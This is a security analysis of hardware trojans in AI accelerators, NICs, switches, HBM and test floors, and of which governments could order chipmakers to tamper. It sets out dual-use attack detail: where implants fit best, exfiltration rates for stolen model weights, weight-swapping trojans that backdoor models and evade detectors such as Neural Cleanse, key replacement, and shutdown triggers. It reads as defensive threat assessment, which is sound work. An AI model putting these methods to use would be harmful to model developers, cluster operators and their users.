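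Neither experiment tested a layout that someone was defending. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, by Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2024), describes a contest in early 2023 that did. Fourteen teams registered to defend six cryptographic circuits, and four passed the qualifying round. Their 23 designers spent an estimated 3,240 hours packing the layouts tightly and removing usable gaps. Three attackers spent about 1,080 hours trying to insert 36 trojans.

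During the contest, the attackers could insert every trojan into every protected layout, but doing so nearly always broke timing limits or design rules. (Design rules set the sizes and spacings that a plant can manufacture, and a single violation can rule a layout out.) Against the best three teams' layouts, one attempt in 108 caused no violations. The attackers then improved their methods and automatically got 18 results without violations. They estimate that manual repairs would bring the total to about 84%.

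That figure rests partly on a rule of thumb about which layouts are repairable, and nobody manufactured the chips. The attackers also received the timing limits and a list of the registers worth attacking. But the rules barred them from using filler and spare cells, which a real attacker could replace.

| | Yang and colleagues | Perez and Pagliarini | Knechtel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | One processor, 2.1 mm² | Four encryption cores | Six cryptographic circuits of about 10,000 to 264,000 cells |
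| Process | 65nm | 65nm | Academic model of a 7nm process |
| Space already in use | 80% | About 70–75% in the target cores | Up to about 95% after defence |
| Size of trojan | Under 0.08% of the chip's area | Raised the space in use by about 1 to 12 percentage points | Under 0.5% more cells |
| Result | Worked on all 10 chips tested | Leaked keys on all 25 chips | About 84% of attempts free of violations, counting estimated repairs |

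The contest weakens the idea that a designer can keep trojans out by filling the empty space. One team removed every run of 20 or more free sites from a circuit called CAST, and the attackers still inserted a data-leaking trojan without breaking a design rule. They made room by undoing or shrinking parts that the circuit didn't strictly need. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) had already found gaps in existing layout defences.

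*A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure* (Eslami, Johara and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to close gaps with much less overhead than earlier defences of this kind. On twelve academic designs at 45nm, it had a negligible effect on speed, power and area. But it counts a gap as dangerous only once it reaches 20 free sites, the same threshold that failed to protect CAST. Eslami and colleagues also say that no commercial layout tool takes security into account, so accelerator designers would have to add even this protection themselves.

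### What changes on a 3nm accelerator

The experiments used circuits thousands of times smaller than an AI accelerator. If 10 billion of a die's transistors form logic gates with ten transistors each, the die has a billion of these gates, about 3,800 times as many as the largest circuit in the contest. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) criticizes public test circuits for being much smaller than industrial chips, but even the industrial chips it refers to have at most tens of millions of connections.

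A large chip has more room for a trojan. If half of an 814-square-millimetre die is logic, and working gates leave 20% of that half free, there are about 81 square millimetres to spare. The 91-gate trojan took up 382 square micrometres at 65nm, so more than 200,000 copies would fit, and at 3nm it would be far smaller. The free space still has to be near the wires the trojan needs, which may be in a crowded part of the chip. Some trojans need no free space. Dorschel and colleagues swapped gates for others that look almost identical but give the opposite output, and such pairs were most common in the newest library they studied, at 28nm.

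A chip's timing leaves room only for additions that delay signals very little. At an assumed 2 gigahertz, a signal has 500 picoseconds to arrive, and Perez and Pagliarini say designers often leave a safety margin in the tens of picoseconds. Yang and colleagues' trigger slowed its wire by about 1.2 picoseconds, which would fit easily within that margin. In the contest, the attackers judged timing violations of several tens of picoseconds too hard to repair completely. A foundry attacker would also have to estimate the designer's timing limits, including which slow paths the designer allowed on purpose.

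The stricter design rules at 3nm caused most of the remaining violations in the contest. The foundry writes those rules and can grant exceptions, so someone in charge of the plant could let a violation through. An engineer acting alone would have to avoid the violation or explain it.

An attacker has less time to insert a change than to study the design. Perez and Pagliarini stress that a busy foundry has the file for only a short time before production starts, which limits insertion. But their change-order software alters only a local part of the layout, so they expect insertion to take no longer on a large chip than on a small one. The attacker can start studying the design much earlier, because a foundry usually makes early versions of a chip months before the final one, and designers reuse blocks from one product to the next. A patient attacker could therefore know most of the final file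 before it arrives.

An attacker would have little chance to test the trojan before production. Yang and colleagues had to manufacture their processor to confirm that their attack worked, because no existing software could simulate the whole processor with the attack in it. A 3nm mask set costs many millions of dollars, and a failed trojan might ruin wafers that the designer is waiting for. A company or government could hide a trial run among a plant's own test wafers, but this would be very hard for one employee.

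The contest's attackers needed about 0.6 person-years, well within the six that the NSA's scale allows for its easiest grade of investment. However, they started with a list of targets. On an accelerator, finding the right target would probably take more work than making the change, and none of these experiments measured how much work that search takes on a chip that large. They also didn't test how much current AI models would speed up the search, so labour estimates based on these experiments may be too high.

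### Packaging houses

A packaging house can't do much to the transistors, but it controls how the dies connect. What it can reach depends on which half of the CoWoS process it handles. The company that mounts the compute dies and memory on the finely wired base, probably TSMC itself for most accelerators, can reach every connection between them. A subcontractor that mounts the finished assembly on the larger substrate receives the dies already joined, so it can reach only the power supply and the links that leave the package.

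The base usually contains only wires. Someone who changed it could cut, join or reroute signals, but a trojan with logic would need transistors, so they would have to add a die or replace an existing one. There is little room for an extra die. Each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections and Rubin has eight stacks, so one accelerator has 16,384 of these high-speed lines, all very short. An added die would have to tap them without degrading the signals, and it would need power and cooling. It would also be much larger than a trojan built into an existing die, so an X-ray might reveal it.

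A simpler possibility is that the packaging house, which receives loose dies, could mount altered ones in their place. But someone would first have to manufacture the altered dies, so the attacker would still need a foundry.

### Memory makers

SK Hynix and Samsung can see and change more than a packaging house can, because they design their memory as well as make it. They have the source code, signal names and test program for every die in the memory stack. The accelerator's designer has no layout of the memory to compare with the silicon, so it checks the stack mostly by testing it from outside.

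The base die is the natural place to alter an HBM stack. Everything the accelerator reads from or writes to the stack passes through it, and it already contains circuits for testing the memory and replacing faulty sections. In HBM4, it is also made with a logic process, which suits complex circuits better than memory processes do.

If TSMC makes SK Hynix's base die, as seems likely, either company could alter it. SK Hynix could add a trojan to the design before sending the file to TSMC, which would manufacture it as sent. TSMC could instead alter the layout, but it would first have to work out what each part does, as with any customer's chip. This would probably take less effort than for an accelerator, because a base die is much simpler and its connections to the memory dies above are easy to recognise. Samsung makes its base die in its own plant, so it has access to both the design and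 the manufacturing.

However, the base die receives addresses and values without any indication of what the data mean. The accelerator usually spreads its data over all the stacks, so each one holds only a part. The accelerator may also add its own error-checking bits, in which case careless changes to the data would show up as memory faults.

### Test floors

Test floor staff work with finished circuits, and their equipment can't add a gate to a die. But they have access that later owners don't, because chips arrive with their test and debugging functions open. Staff normally close these functions at the end of testing by burning tiny fuses. Someone could leave a function open, write a weaker security setting, or pass a chip that should have failed. This tampering requires no knowledge of the layout, and the person doing it can choose individual chips by serial number.

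Secret keys are the most valuable thing on the test floor. In one common method, a company generates a key outside the chip and then writes it into the chip. Flashbots points out that whoever generates the key can keep a copy. If each accelerator in the example cluster had one 256-bit key, the keys would total 3.2 megabytes. Anyone with a copy of them could sign messages as though they came from those chips, without changing the silicon.

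The chip can instead make its own key, from electrical noise or from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. Then nobody has to handle the key, although Flashbots warns that someone might still extract it from a chip that isn't yet locked. It suggests generating the key as late as possible, for example when the operator receives the chip, because as many as ten parties may have access to the chip during packaging and testing.

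Even when a chip makes its own key, the manufacturer has to record the matching public key in a database, which customers use to tell genuine chips from fakes. An attacker who could add an entry to that database from the test floor wouldn't need to steal a key, because a fake device with a registered key would pass as genuine.

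## Working out what an implant could achieve in a cluster

An attacker who can alter the chips used in an AI cluster has four main aims to choose from: stealing a model's weights, stealing keys or weakening the isolation between users, corrupting training or outputs, and disabling chips on command. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists model corruption, backdoors and the extraction of information as uses for trojans in GPUs and TPUs. It doesn't list disabling chips, though a trojan that does this is probably the easiest of the four to build. An attacker might also achieve any of these aims by altering firmware instead of silicon.

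Each chip in the cluster gives an implant a different view of the data and a different route to the outside.

| Chip | What an implant there can read | Can an outsider's signal reach it? | Can it send data out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Weights, inputs and results in usable form | Indirectly, in a prompt or a customer's program | Only through the server and a NIC |
| NIC | Everything entering or leaving the server, unless another chip has encrypted it | Yes, if it handles outside traffic | Yes, on the same condition |
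| Switch ASIC | All passing traffic, unless the endpoints encrypt it | Yes, on the same condition | It can copy or redirect packets |
| HBM base die | Raw contents of one memory stack | Only as stored data | No, it connects only to the accelerator |

Operators usually keep the network between accelerators separate from the one that reaches the internet, so most of a cluster's NICs and switches never receive packets from outsiders. But in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, BlueField-4 uses the same die as the NICs that connect the accelerators, so the same implant could be present on both networks.

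### Silicon that is older than its target

A designer often finishes the layout file a year or more before the chip reaches customers in quantity, and the chip may then run for four or five years. Over that time the owner will change the models, the software and probably the network. *Evil from Within*, a 2024 security conference paper by Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, explains that this is difficult for an attacker because companies build accelerators without reference to any particular model, and the model an attacker wants to corrupt usually doesn't exist when the chip is made.

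Whether an implant can be finished at the foundry depends on its target. Software decides where each weight sits in memory and which core multiplies it, and an update can change both. But the AES encryption standard, the basic format of a network packet and the way a multiplier adds up its partial results have all stayed the same for many years, so an implant aimed at one of them can be complete when it leaves the foundry.

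For less stable targets, an attacker can program the trojan after the chip is in use, as Warnecke and colleagues did, or alter the model to suit the chip. A third approach is to attack arithmetic that all models use. Researchers have tried each approach on an AI accelerator design, but never on a data-centre GPU.

### Stealing model weights

Suppose a model has two trillion parameters at one byte each. Published models are already about that size. Kimi reports 2.8 trillion parameters for K3, and DeepSeek reports 1.6 trillion for V4 Pro. DeepSeek stores many of V4 Pro's parameters in half a byte each, so one byte per parameter is a high estimate.

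Two trillion bytes are 16 trillion bits, and the time to send them is 16 trillion divided by the rate in bits per second.

| Rate | All the weights | Weights compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter | One 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kbit/s | About 500 years | About 73 years | A quarter of a second |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 27 days | Under a millisecond |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 38 minutes | Under a microsecond |

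The compressed figures use a result from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). A thief can compress a model further than usual, because the stolen copy doesn't have to work until it has been repaired with more training. Brown and colleagues compressed a model of 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter and repaired it by training on a billion tokens (word fragments). It lost 1.6% on a standard knowledge test. The saving is about sevenfold for weights that start at one byte each. The paper's figure of 16-fold is for weights that start at 16 bits.

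Larger models may compress further. Brown and colleagues suggest, based only on measurements of the error in the weights, that a model of 70 billion parameters could shrink to 0.1 bits per parameter. They did not show that the repaired model would still perform well. If a two-trillion-parameter model could be compressed as much, sending it at 1 Mbit/s would take a little over two days.

A small trojan couldn't compress the weights, because the method needs a program with access to the model. The program splits the weights into groups, finds a short list of typical patterns and replaces each group with references to that list. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief already controls the server, and leave hardware security out of their analysis. The compressed column therefore applies to an implant that lets malicious software in, and probably not to one that steals the weights by itself.

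Many chips could also share the work. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of a model. If all 100,000 accelerators in the example cluster took part, each would have to send 160 million bits, which would take 44 hours at 1 kbit/s, compared with 500 years for a single chip. But the chips are identical, so something would have to tell each one which part of the model to send, and the attacker would have to collect and reassemble the parts.

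Sharing the work doesn't reduce the total either, because two terabytes still have to leave the building. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that a cap on outgoing data limits theft by any network route. Rinberg and colleagues say that companies serving models to users often let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of their data centres. A leak of 1 Gbit/s would add 10.8 terabytes a day, which should be easy to notice. A leak of 1 Mbit/s would add only 10.8 gigabytes a day and might pass as normal traffic, but it would take 185 days, and by then the owner may have released a better model. Rinberg and colleagues also say that a slow leak may deliver a model only after it has lost its value.

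The thief could hide the data inside the model's ordinary replies. Brown and colleagues calculate the time this takes, in days, as

compressed size ÷ (E × N × s)

where E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N the number of accounts the thief controls and s the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. Their text-only user receives ten pages a day, or 5,000 words, which is about 240,000 bits. With an assumed 10,000 accounts and a tenth of the bits available, the thief gets 240 million bits a day. Even the version compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter would take about 26 years. Images, speech and video carry far more bits per user, so theft through replies is a bigger danger for services that produce them.

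An implant has to recognise the weights before it can send them, and they look much like any other large block of numbers. The NIC is the best place for the implant, because a server usually loads its model over the network and a NIC can also send packets. The *Threat Landscape* survey mentions an attack in which someone with physical access to a GPU extracts entire neural networks from unencrypted traffic on PCIe, the connection that joins GPUs and NICs to a server's main processor. An implant in a NIC would have access to some of the same traffic. If the owner keeps the weights encrypted until they reach the accelerator, an implant in the NIC can't read them, and one in the accelerator can't send them out on its own.

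Encryption poses the same problem for an implant in a switch. An implant in an HBM base die is in a worse position than any of these, since the die holds only fragments of the model and can't send anything beyond the accelerator. Stealing the weights directly is therefore a poor use of an implant, unless it is in a NIC that handles them unencrypted and has a fast, poorly monitored connection to the outside. An attacker would usually do better to steal something small that makes a conventional break-in easier.

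### Stealing keys or weakening isolation

A 256-bit key is 62.5 billion times smaller than the weights in the example. Limits on the volume of outgoing traffic can't realistically stop an implant from sending out the key, because it would fit in a single short message.

*Patching FPGAs* (2024) shows what such an implant might do in a chip's root of trust. The researchers targeted OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, running on an FPGA. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure. In four case studies, they inserted trojans by altering the file that configures the FPGA. The trojans copied signals from an AES circuit, sent secret keys out over a serial link and, in one case, replaced secret keys.

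Replacing a key with one the attacker already knows is especially useful, because the implant then doesn't have to send anything out of the building. An implant that made the chip's random numbers predictable would have a similar effect on any keys the chip generated from them.

The researchers edited a configuration file, which is much easier than altering a finished layout, and they left factory-made chips to future work. Perez and Pagliarini leaked keys from manufactured chips, but those were small encryption cores at 65nm. Nobody has published a key-stealing trojan in the root of trust of a 3nm accelerator. The timing problem is mild here, though, because a root of trust changes slowly and several companies share the Caliptra design.

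How useful a stolen key is depends on what it protects. If it encrypts traffic, the attacker still needs a copy of the traffic. If it identifies a chip, the attacker can impersonate that chip, perhaps to persuade a model's owner to send weights to a machine the attacker controls. On the NSA's scale, a stolen key falls in the middle grade, as a weakness for later use.

The best place for the implant is the chip that holds the key. An accelerator holds its own identity key, and the NIC often holds the keys for encrypted network traffic, since many NICs do the encryption. A switch usually receives only the encrypted data.

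Isolation prevents one program or customer from reading another's data. Yang and colleagues broke it in a small processor by changing the single bit that records a program's privileges. Such an implant requires no information about AI models, and an attacker triggers it by running a particular program. Any customer who rents time on a cloud server can run programs there, but an outsider would need an employee's account or an earlier break-in to run them on a company's private training cluster.

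A NIC is also a good place for an implant meant to break isolation, because it reads and writes server memory directly. The server's main processor can limit which memory the NIC can access, so the implant's reach depends on how the operator has set those limits. A trojan in a switch could deliver one customer's packets to another, but this does little harm if the packets are encrypted.

### Corrupting training or outputs

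An implant that corrupts a model doesn't have to send any data out. It may not even need to identify the model it is attacking, if random errors are enough. But training can tolerate some noise, and operators watch its progress closely. The implant would therefore have to cause enough errors to matter without causing an obvious failure. The result might be a slightly worse model, or a few weeks wasted while engineers looked for a bug.

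Making a model fail in a chosen way is harder, and the timing problem is worst here. Warnecke and colleagues addressed this with a trojan that stays dormant until someone programs it. They added it to a commercial machine-learning accelerator design from Xilinx (now part of AMD) and ran the altered design on an FPGA board. The trojan sits in the circuit that loads weights from memory. When it detects certain memory addresses, it replaces the weights as they arrive. The copy in memory stays the same, so a check of the model file would find nothing wrong.

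The attack targeted a model that recognises traffic signs. Its backdoor was designed to change as few weights as possible, so that a small circuit could store them. With 30 weights changed, the model classified a stop sign as a right-of-way sign about 78% of the time when the sign bore a particular pattern covering 6.25% of the image. Accuracy on normal images stayed at about 94%, the same as for the unaltered model in the accelerator's 8-bit format. The trojan made the accelerator's circuit 0.24% larger and didn't slow it down.

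Small updates to a model wouldn't necessarily defeat the attack. In separate software tests, Warnecke and colleagues trained three models further for 20 rounds, and the backdoors still worked between 79% and 92% of the time on average.

However, the attacker needs access twice. Someone must insert the trojan before or during manufacture, and someone must later reach the working device, extract its model, calculate the changes and load them. In their experiment, Warnecke and colleagues loaded the changes by reconfiguring the FPGA. A chip whose circuits are fixed at manufacture can't be reconfigured this way, so the trojan would need its own hidden programming channel, which they described but didn't build.

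Warnecke and colleagues argue that the attack carries over easily to factory-made chips, noting that Google's TPU has a similar architecture. This seems right for the circuit that swaps the weights. But a large language model runs across many accelerators, and the software may put its weights at different addresses each time it loads them. The attacker would have to track those changes on every accelerator. Warnecke and colleagues suggest reordering the weights to stop their trojan. An attacker able to do all this would also already have a copy of the model. The implant would then be useful mainly for hiding the corruption, and a spy who only wanted the weights could stop at the second step.

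*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits the attack between the model and the chip. It alters up to three of the model's neurons to give unusually high values when an image contains a small pattern. The altered model still classifies the image correctly, so tests of the model alone find nothing. A simple circuit added to the chip detects the high values and raises the score of the attacker's chosen answer.

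The tests covered three image-recognition networks (LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18) and four standard image datasets. With one altered neuron, the attack succeeded every time when both the model and the chip were altered, but at most 0.6% of the time when only the model was. With three altered neurons in random layers, it succeeded at least 93% of the time. The altered models lost less than three percentage points of accuracy on normal images. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, two standard tools for finding backdoored models, detected none of the altered models.

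Amgain and colleagues' trojan circuit covered at most 100 square micrometres in a 45nm process. This figure comes from design software, since they didn't manufacture a chip. The largest accelerator they designed covered 2.8 square millimetres, about 1/290 the area of an 814-square-millimetre accelerator die.

HAMLOCK would be harder to carry out on a data-centre GPU than its success rates suggest. Amgain and colleagues studied specialised chips for small devices and excluded GPUs. In their scenario, the hardware supplier also handles the model and decides which part of the chip computes which neuron, but a company that owns a frontier model normally does both itself. A foundry would therefore need an accomplice at that company to alter the weights. On a general-purpose chip, the accomplice would also have to make the compiler (the software that translates the model into instructions for the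 chip) send the altered neurons to the altered circuits.

No one has tried either attack on a model that writes text. An image classifier gives a single answer, so changing one score is enough to change the answer, but a language model generates thousands of tokens one after another. Forcing one of them might have no effect or might ruin a line of code, depending on when it happens.

The accelerator is the best place for a targeted attack because it handles both the weights and the intermediate results. NICs and switches could alter the numbers that accelerators exchange during training. Nvidia's NVLink switches can add up results from several accelerators in transit, so they handle those numbers in usable form. An HBM base die is a poor choice because an implant there couldn't easily identify which stored values matter.

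### Disabling chips on command

A trojan can stop a chip using almost no information about what the chip is doing. *TROJAN-GUARD* (2025), a study of ways to detect trojans, includes a simple example for a RISC-V processor. The trojan counts certain common instructions and, once the count passes 100, replaces the program's instructions with one that means "stop for debugging". The researchers inserted this trojan into the design's source code, whereas a foundry would have to add the equivalent gates to a layout.

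A counter like that would stop the chip almost as soon as it started work, and factory tests would probably expose it. A longer counter could wait for months, but the attacker would have to set the date before knowing who would own the chips or whether there would be a crisis then. To disable chips on command, the attacker would have to get a signal to them.

In an ageing attack, the attacker cannot control when the errors start. In *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, Heidary and Joardar (2026) swapped the input wires of adders inside a multiplier. Since A + B equals B + A, the multiplier still gives the right answer and passes its tests. But the swap puts some transistors under electrical stress for more of the time, which gradually slows them. Eventually some results arrive too late for the chip's clock and come out wrong.

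Heidary and Joardar simulated multipliers of 6 to 16 bits in a 22nm process from GlobalFoundries. In one 8-bit design, rewiring every adder on the slowest path added 29% to the delay after four years, compared with normal ageing. They also estimated how the resulting errors would affect several AI models. Accuracy stayed roughly level at first, because the simulated chips had a safety margin for four years of normal ageing. After four years, the accuracy loss reached 64% in the worst case. BERT, a small language model used to classify sentences as positive or negative, lost about 15%.

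The attack suits AI chips in one respect, since every model multiplies numbers, which removes the timing problem. The rewiring also adds no gates for an inspector to find. But nobody has manufactured such a chip, and a 3nm GPU has different transistors and safety margins. Many owners would replace their accelerators after four years anyway. An owner who noticed the errors earlier could probably run the chips at a lower clock speed, which gives slow signals more time to arrive. That would reduce performance somewhat, but the owner wouldn't suddenly lose the cluster.

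NICs and switches are better places than accelerators for a trojan meant to cause a shutdown at a chosen moment, because they read packets in normal operation. A particular pattern in a packet could trigger the trojan, and packet formats are stable enough for the attacker to choose the pattern years ahead. Chips on the outside network are exposed to such a signal, but chips on the inner network would need it to come from an insider, a compromised server or another implant. An outsider could reach an accelerator through a prompt, but software converts the text into numbers first, and the attacker would have to predict those numbers years in advance. An HBM base die is even harder to reach, because it receives only the data that the accelerator stores.

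Losing the switches would stop the example cluster almost as completely as losing the accelerators, and the switches come from far fewer wafers. Operators of large clusters expect individual chips to fail, so they regularly save the state of a training run and can resume it on other machines. They can't resume the run if most of the switches fail within a few minutes. Spares made from the same masks would have the same trojan, so the operator would have to find and block the signal, buy switches of another design, or wait months for chips from clean masks.

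## Judging which governments could order tampering

A trojan that waits years for a shutdown signal would be more useful to a government preparing for a crisis than to a thief. Four governments have real power over TSMC, Samsung or SK Hynix. TSMC is based in Taiwan, and Samsung and SK Hynix are based in South Korea. The United States controls technology that all three need, and its companies place most of TSMC's orders. All three have plants in China, which also claims Taiwan as its territory. These governments have often told chipmakers where to build or whom to supply. There is much less evidence that any of them could make a company secretly alter a customer's chip.

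### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan's government owns about 6% of TSMC through its National Development Fund and has a representative on the board. This gives it influence but not control, since foreign investors own most of the shares. Its legal powers matter more, because TSMC needs official approval to make large investments abroad or to take its newest processes out of the country. State companies also supply TSMC's electricity and water.

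South Korea's National Pension Service holds minority stakes in both Samsung and SK Hynix, and the government can block exports of listed "national core technologies", including advanced memory. It also has informal power, because executives have good reason to stay on friendly terms with a government that can pardon them. South Korean presidents have pardoned the heads of both business groups after criminal convictions, Chey Tae-won of SK in 2015 and Lee Jae-yong of Samsung in 2022.

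In a war, either government could use its mobilisation laws to requisition factories. But those laws are for taking over production openly, and neither government has publicly claimed the power to order secret changes to a customer's chip.

### The United States

American tools and design software are so common in advanced chip plants that the United States applies its export rules to chips made in Taiwan. In 2020 it used those rules to make TSMC stop supplying Huawei, then one of TSMC's largest customers. A rule from November 2026 also covers packaging houses. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the rule sharply cuts back a fast track for chips that pass through approved packagers. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in other countries, but Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging houses may also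 lose some business.

Washington offers money too. TSMC's Arizona subsidiary secured a subsidy of up to $6.6 billion in November 2024, according to GovConExec. According to Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, the Trump administration is also threatening Samsung and SK Hynix with higher tariffs unless they make more chips in the United States, and the US trade office has proposed extra duties of up to 25% on Korean products. The United States also provides military protection, keeping troops in South Korea and selling Taiwan most of its imported weapons.

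Even so, the companies don't always do what Washington wants. SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, had planned to build two flash-memory plants in New York for about $45 billion. SK Hynix wanted US permission to send more equipment to its plant in Dalian, China, partly to help pay for the American expansion. The approval stalled, and Solidigm gave up its option on the New York land, according to a Reuters report cited in *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

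### China and the mainland plants

None of the companies' main plants in mainland China is known for making frontier accelerators or HBM.

| Company | Main mainland plants | What they make or do | US licence position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Nanjing, Shanghai | Logic chips at 16nm and older | Annual licence for Nanjing |
| Samsung | Xi'an, Suzhou | Flash memory; packaging and testing | Annual licence |
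| SK Hynix | Wuxi, Dalian, Chongqing | Ordinary DRAM memory; flash memory; packaging | Annual licence, but extra equipment for Dalian held up |

The plants need American equipment, so both Washington and Beijing can pressure them. Until the end of 2025 they had "validated end-user" status, a standing permission to receive controlled equipment. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States was ending this status for TSMC's Nanjing plant after doing the same for Samsung and SK Hynix. Jin and Lee (2025) reported that the United States then granted TSMC an annual licence, which spares each supplier from applying separately. Samsung and SK Hynix received similar licences for 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Grants TSMC Annual Licence To Import US Chipmaking Tools into China*.

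All three companies therefore depend on Washington to renew their annual licences in 2027. *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (Wang, 2026) reported in November that Washington was still holding back approval for the Dalian equipment despite the annual licences. A bill called the MATCH Act would also restrict sales and servicing of advanced tools from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Its effect on these plants would depend on the final text.

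Samsung and SK Hynix are staying in China, though. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) describes both companies raising their spending on equipment for their Chinese flash plants through 2027, which gives Beijing more assets to threaten.

China has shown that it will punish foreign companies through their business on the mainland. In 2017 it shut most of Lotte's stores in China after the South Korean group gave up land for an American missile-defence system. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products made by Micron, the American memory company. It may soon be able to put pressure on Samsung and SK hynix too. Both have reportedly arranged to license patents on a technique for bonding memory wafers together from YMTC, a Chinese flash maker. *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing* (Downing,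 2026) explains that a draft rule would require Beijing's approval to export the technique.

Chinese law also comes closest to imposing a general duty to help with espionage. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep its secrets. Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends, particularly abroad, but a plant manager in Nanjing who received a request from the security services couldn't count on a court to back a refusal.

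### Why a secret order is harder to enforce

Unlike a tariff or a licence refusal, a secret order to alter a chip works only while it stays secret, so the company can defeat it by telling the customer. The government could still punish the company afterwards, but it would have lost the implant and would have to explain what it had asked for.

Obeying an order to tamper with chips would also put more of TSMC's business at risk than obeying an order to stop supplying a customer. When TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, it lost one customer, and the others could see why. If TSMC altered a customer's chip, every customer would have reason to wonder whether its own chips had been altered.

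There is no public evidence that a government has given a foundry such an order. The nearest cases involve companies that control their own products. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would weaken the lock on one iPhone. Apple publicly fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. In early 2025 the British government reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. British law forbade Apple to reveal the order, but newspapers reported it within weeks, and Apple withdrew the encryption feature from Britain.

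These cases show that democratic governments make such demands, sometimes in secret. They are poor evidence of how often companies refuse, because an order that a company quietly obeyed would probably not have become public. Intelligence agencies have also avoided refusal by owning the supplier, as the CIA and its West German counterpart did with Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines.

A government could also ask a foundry for something smaller, such as a copy of a customer's layout file or of the keys written into chips on a test floor. This would involve fewer people, leave no evidence in the silicon, and be easier to present to an executive as ordinary cooperation on national security. These requests probably deserve attention before altered masks do.

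### A quiet order from a friendly government

If Taiwan's government wanted a way to disable accelerators, or South Korea's wanted a hidden function in memory stacks, officials would need someone senior enough to protect the operation inside the company and at least one engineer who could change the mask data. Government analysts could study the layout themselves, so a handful of company staff might be enough at first. But the number who know would tend to grow over the years, because the designer may revise the chip, engineers may investigate odd test results, and people change jobs.

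Neither government has an obvious reason to risk tampering with American customers' chips. Both rely on the United States for their defence, and both economies depend heavily on chip exports. An implant, if discovered, could damage both the alliance and the industry.

The United States has a clearer motive, since it wants to keep advanced chips away from Chinese military and AI projects. But a foundry would be an awkward place to tamper with them. The H20, an accelerator that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, reportedly uses the same die as the H100 with parts switched off, so a change to the mask data would also have put the implant in H100s in American data centres. Tampering would be easier at Nvidia, which has the source code, signs the firmware and is under American jurisdiction. TSMC would manufacture any hidden feature that Nvidia put into the design.

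Customers would keep buying while the tampering stayed secret, and many would probably have to keep buying for a while afterwards. TSMC makes nearly all frontier accelerators, so a company that cancelled its orders might wait years for equivalent chips. This weakens the threat of losing customers in the short term. In the longer term, customers and their governments would probably spend heavily on replacing a foundry caught tampering.

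### Chinese pressure on mainland business

China could threaten to close a mainland plant unless the parent company altered a chip made elsewhere. The subsidiary's managers would have to pass the demand to headquarters in Taiwan or South Korea, which would then have to pass it to engineers at a plant outside China. Any of these people could report it to their own government, which would have strong reasons to stop it. China would do better to recruit one of those engineers directly.

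TSMC also has little to gain by agreeing. According to GovConExec, the Nanjing plant brought in about 2.4% of its revenue, a figure from the 2024 annual report. In the same year, about 70% came from customers based in North America. Suppose that refusing would cost TSMC a year of Nanjing's revenue, and that agreeing and getting caught would cost it a year of North American revenue. On money alone, agreeing makes sense only if the chance of getting caught is below

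2.4 ÷ 70 ≈ 3.4%

This calculation leaves out a lot. If customers had no other supplier and TSMC lost only a tenth of its North American revenue, the threshold would rise to 34%. China could also stop its own companies from buying TSMC's chips, which would put about 11% of TSMC's 2024 revenue at risk, though Chinese buyers would suffer too. The calculation also can't account for threats against employees or their families in China.

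The Korean companies are more exposed to Chinese pressure than TSMC. By industry estimates, Samsung makes a third or more of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes a similar share of its ordinary DRAM in Wuxi. Losing one of those plants would hurt its owner much more than losing the Nanjing plant would hurt TSMC. But HBM is now one of both companies' most valuable products, and its main buyers are American.

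Beijing could order tampering with parts made on the mainland through the local plant, without going to the company's headquarters. Drives and ordinary memory modules in an AI cluster could contain dies from Xi'an, Dalian or Wuxi, and Nanjing's process is advanced enough for a server's management controller. An implant in a flash die would be of little use if the owner encrypts data before storing it, but a management controller can operate a server remotely. For a buyer worried about this scenario, finding out where the controllers come from is more urgent than asking about the accelerators.

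Buyers could replace an ordinary memory or management chip much more easily than an accelerator, so if someone exposed tampering at a mainland plant, the supplier would probably lose sales of that chip quickly. Customers would also ask what else the parent company had agreed to.

### Chinese control of Taiwan

A government that took control of Taiwan would not need to persuade TSMC. It could put its own people in charge of the plants and give orders directly, and employees who objected would have much less protection. The people who prepared the masks, chose the target and tested the result would still have to know, but keeping the secret inside the plant would be much easier than in the other two scenarios.

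Keeping the plants running would be the hard part. They need foreign equipment, spare parts, chemicals and frequent visits from service engineers, all of which the United States and its allies would probably cut off after an invasion. ASML can also reportedly disable its most advanced machines remotely. Western customers would know that the plants were under new control, so governments would probably ban new purchases for sensitive uses, and designers would stop sending new layout files.

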